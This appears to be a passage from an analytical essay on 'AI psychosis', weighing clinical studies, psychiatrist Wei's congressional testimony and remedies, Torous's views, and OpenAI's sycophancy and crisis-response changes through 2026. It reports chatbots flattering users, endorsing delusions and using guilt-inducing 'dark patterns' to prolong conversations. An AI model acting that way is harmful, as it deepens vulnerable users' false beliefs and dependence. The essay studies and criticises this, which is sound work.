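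*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, classifies cases more finely, separating patients whose chatbot use worsened their psychosis from those who only had delusions about AI. In the first group, a chatbot can be a "catalyst" that brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, an "amplifier" of existing symptoms, a "coauthor" of a harmful story or the "object" of the delusion. A catalyst would be the most worrying answer to the question Wei leaves open, but it is also the hardest to establish from medical notes, because a first episode that was about to happen anyway would look the same.

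### The label and the numbers

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The reports also cover quite different conditions, including drug-induced mania, and using a single name for all of them makes them look more alike than they are.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* also objects to the comparison with folie à deux. In the classic condition, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close who doesn't have the illness, but a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues partly anticipate this in *Technological folie à deux*. They claim only that the loop resembles the condition in extreme cases, and they say they use "belief" and "delusion" as shorthand for a role the chatbot plays. The objection counts against the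 name, but a loop between a person and a chatbot could still work as they describe.

The most widely quoted number is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin put that at about 560,000 people and urge caution about the automated analysis behind it. With about 800 million weekly users, a system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms. It could also miss people whose delusions sound like ordinary questions.

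Even a perfect count would measure signs of psychosis or mania in conversations, not harm caused by those conversations. Some of ChatGPT's users would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots had no effect, and the figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT encouraged them, calmed them or made no difference. The 38 Danish patients are also 0.07% of their group, but the match is a coincidence and not confirmation, because the Danish figure counts apparent harm in the notes of people already receiving psychiatric care.

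A reader survey by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI psychosis is rare. A blog's readers don't represent all chatbot users, and families may not hear about a delusion that someone shares only with a chatbot. But the result is plausible, and it is evidence against the idea that heavy chatbot use commonly leads to psychosis. Wei makes no claim about how common these delusions are, so the result is less of a problem for Wei's argument. Even if chatbots seriously worsened delusions in only one user in 100,000, they would do so in 8,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

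## Wei's proposed remedies and what the companies have done

At the hearing, Rick Allen of Georgia asked Wei what Congress should require of companies so that general-purpose chatbots don't encourage delusional thinking. According to Rev's transcript, Wei wanted companies first to disclose how often crises occur, how they handle them and how much trouble users have with reality testing. Disclosure would show how large the problem is but wouldn't by itself change what chatbots say. Wei's written testimony goes further, with seven recommendations. Six relate to delusions and cover transparency, informed consent, independent validation, human oversight, ethical design, and research and monitoring, while the seventh covers privacy.

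### What Wei recommends

Wei's recommendation on ethical design comes closest to addressing the cause that Wei identifies. Wei wants chatbots to model healthy relationships, including boundaries, and wants developers to stop designing solely for engagement and remove "dark patterns" that prolong conversations, such as a companion's guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye. OpenAI would have to change an established practice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial at the time. Wei's recommendations don't mention approval ratings, which are also a source of flattery.

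Under transparency, Wei lists figures that would help outsiders judge the risk, including how often conversations involve psychosis or other crises and what happened next, how many users become attached or dependent, and how many use a chatbot for emotional support for long periods or have difficulty stopping. Figures on prolonged use could reveal a risk before anyone reaches a crisis. None of the written measures counts how often a chatbot endorses a false belief, the failure at the center of Wei's argument, though Wei's request at the hearing for data on reality testing partly fills that gap.

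Companies would also have to report such figures per person. Wei cites surveys in which about 25 to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health. By contrast, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations served emotional or psychological needs, and OpenAI that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Wei suspects that the company figures miss some mental health use. They also count conversations or messages rather than people, and a small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. For example, if a third of users had one emotional conversation in every twelve, and everyone used the chatbot equally often, fewer than 3% of all conversations would be emotional.

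Wei's proposal for independent validation is narrower. Outside experts would test chatbots marketed for mental health and retest them as the models changed. They could catch a therapy chatbot that accepts a user's claim to be dead. But the requirement wouldn't cover ChatGPT, which isn't marketed as a therapist, although many of the reported delusions involve it. At the hearing, Wei also suggested that parents could look up independent safety ratings for the chatbots their children use. Such ratings could cover any product.

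Wei would apply human oversight more widely, to any chatbot that engages in emotional support. She wants a pathway to human review, and anonymized logs of successful and failed attempts to escalate a crisis. A reviewer might recognize mania that a chatbot had treated as enthusiasm. But the man who sees 11:11 everywhere might never say anything that triggered a review. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 560,000 people a week implied by OpenAI's estimate, they would need about 93,000 hours a week, the work of more than 2,300 full-time staff. They would also be reading some of users' most private conversations.

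Wei suggests adverse event reporting for harm that companies can't see, mandatory for some people and voluntary for others. It could begin with the most serious risks to keep the number of reports manageable. A psychiatrist who admitted a delusional patient could record which chatbot the patient had used and for how long. A cluster of reports after an update might reveal a fault like the one in the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The reports couldn't establish how common the harm is, because publicity would affect how many people reported it.

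Wei doubts the simplest remedy, reminding users that they are talking to an AI. In the testimony, Wei says there is "little to no research" suggesting that these reminders reduce dependence or overuse, or improve reality-based thinking. At the hearing, Wei questioned whether they would help someone who thinks AI is God-like. Such a person already knows it is an AI, so the reminder doesn't address the false belief that it is God-like. It might do more for someone who thinks a human lover is typing the replies.

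### Where Torous differs

John Torous was more favorable to labels and said that even a crude one could stay on the screen the whole time. He was answering a question about chatbots that pose as licensed therapists, where a label contradicts the user's mistaken belief. Jennifer King warned that people often don't notice or read such labels.

Torous also gives the government a larger role. He wants the National Institutes of Health or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to develop public safety tests that anyone could run on a chatbot, so that companies would compete on the results. These tests could cover ChatGPT, which Wei's validation requirement would miss. In *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI*, he also asks Congress to support secure ways for companies to share data with regulators and researchers. He notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have begun to support reporting or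 research on mental health, but he thinks companies have little incentive to invest in safety unless lawmakers require it.

Torous wants clear rules on which therapy products need FDA clearance before sale and how to monitor them afterward. He told the subcommittee that the agency would need new powers, because it regulates many of these chatbots in the same risk class as contact lenses. Companies can also avoid medical rules by promising to reduce stress rather than anxiety. Wei doesn't assign any of the recommended work to particular agencies.

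The two psychiatrists also interpret the clinical evidence differently. Wei finds promise in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot whose users had a 51% reduction in depression after eight weeks, but notes that the comparison group was only on a waiting list. Torous replies in his statement that "everything beats a waitlist control". He says that no chatbot making mental health claims has well-designed, replicated evidence of meaningful clinical benefit. He would compare therapy with ordinary conversation, for example by having a control group talk to ChatGPT about the weather, to separate the effect of the therapy from the comfort of having something to talk to.

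### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI had begun making changes before the hearing. On 4 August 2025, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. These suggestions only gently discourage long use, because users can dismiss them by pressing "Keep chatting." Someone who thinks the chatbot is about to reveal a secret has a strong reason to do so.

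OpenAI released GPT-5 three days later. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal, so training now penalized flattery. Of OpenAI's responses, this one relates most directly to Wei's complaint about excessive agreement. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

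Those results depend on how well the scoring detected sycophancy. It might miss a reply that calmly builds on a false premise, because such a reply contains no praise. User approval also still influenced the product, since the router that chooses which GPT-5 model answers learned partly from users' preferences.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users objected. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called the loss of GPT-4o the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. On 8 August, he also posted OpenAI's announcement that Plus subscribers could keep using the model. Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* reports that Sam Altman then promised a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o." Bringing GPT-4o back weakened the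 effect of the new training, because the people most attached to the old model were probably the most likely to return to it.

### Teenagers and people in crisis

On 2 September, OpenAI set out its plans for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company was starting to send conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. That could improve a reply in a crisis, but only if the system detected the distress, and a person delighted by a grandiose delusion may show none.

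Wei's testimony cites two OpenAI pages from later that month, Altman's 16 September statement on teen safety and the 29 September announcement of parental controls. Wei welcomed the limits that stop teenagers from getting information about suicide methods by claiming to be writing a play, but noted that they did not cover adults. Wei called parental controls a helpful added layer but said nobody yet knew whether they were enough. Wei had heard from a colleague that age verification was unreliable, and Torous warned against using it as a "band-aid" for a product that responds badly to children. These measures mainly restrict dangerous information and give parents more control, so they would not have helped the 56-year-old man Guthrie described at the hearing.

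Wei also points out that companies have sometimes chosen not to publish system cards, the safety reports that some companies release with their models. Because publication is voluntary, a company can withhold a report when it would be most useful.

### The October 2025 changes

On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. The company published its results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) on 27 October, three weeks before Wei testified. The paper reported three comparisons for conversations involving psychosis, mania and related symptoms.

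| Material | Judged by | Earlier model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | OpenAI's estimate | August GPT-5 | 65% fewer replies that broke its guidelines |
| 677 replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Automated graders | August GPT-5 | 92% acceptable, up from 27% |

The clinicians' result is the most informative, because people outside the company made the judgments. It is also the least favorable to the new model, which would still have given about 61 undesired replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health tests, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of professional opinion.

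The jump from 27% to 92% calls for more caution. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI also used the same kind of written guidelines to teach the model and to track its progress. At the hearing, Torous advised caution whenever one language model grades another, and said that a person should at least check the results. Still, the August model failed most of these cases even though OpenAI had already trained it against sycophancy, so reducing flattery in general evidently didn't teach it to handle delusions.

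As an example of a good response, OpenAI published a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT tells him, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It suggests calming exercises and asks whether he would talk to a professional, friend or relative. This is far better than confirming the belief, and it directs him toward people who can help him check it against reality. But the reply attributes his experience largely to stress, although thought insertion is a classic symptom of psychosis. It also doesn't ask about sleep, drugs or when the experience began, so Wei's complaint that chatbots ask too few questions about context applies here too.

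OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in October. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the update extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania. Under the update, models should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas, and should support the person's ties to the wider world. OpenAI also promised to include emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies in its standard tests for future models. Publishing the results would meet part of Wei's request for transparency.

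Before those results came out, Altman said that the serious mental health risks had been mitigated, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025). The clinicians' ratings support the more modest claim that OpenAI had reduced the risks, but its new model still gave many undesired replies in difficult cases.

### Warmth, choice and newer models

OpenAI argues that warmth and choice are worth keeping. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026, the company said some paying users had wanted the model back for creative work and its conversational warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It had since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models. It also wanted to reduce preachy replies and unnecessary refusals, on the principle of "treating adults like adults". Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but with hundreds of millions of users,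 that could be several hundred thousand people.

The argument has some merit. Wei also values a nonjudgmental place to reflect, and a person who feels scolded may stop confiding in anyone. A good therapist can be warm while questioning a belief, but training a model to do both may be harder. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) cites an Oxford Internet Institute paper in which optimizing language models for warmth made them less reliable. Letting users choose a tone is therefore safer if their choice doesn't make the model less likely to disagree. The users most likely to choose the warmest setting may also be those who most need to hear disagreement.

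In March 2026, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". AI companions use similar hints of a secret to delay users who are saying goodbye, so the change fits Wei's call to eliminate dark patterns. In August, the company clarified in its Model Spec how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That rule is especially relevant to the man with the numbers, who might assume there is a message and ask only what it means.

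Testing has also come closer to reproducing the feedback loop that worries Wei. An August 2026 update from OpenAI on GPT-5.6 includes mental health tests with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. Unlike a fixed list of messages, a simulated user can respond to each answer, so these tests can show whether the model's replies get worse as the user grows more insistent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation that used challenging prompts. It also says that models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. But most people who chat with ChatGPT don't use Astra. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began moving ordinary chats on 7 October to GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and to the smaller GPT-6 Luna for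 free users. Astra's results therefore can't establish how safely the free version of ChatGPT responds.

OpenAI has also developed safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. They could reveal a delusion that builds over weeks, when each conversation may look harmless alone. But when OpenAI introduced the summaries, it used them only for self-harm and harm to others, and the areas it named for possible expansion were biology and cybersecurity.
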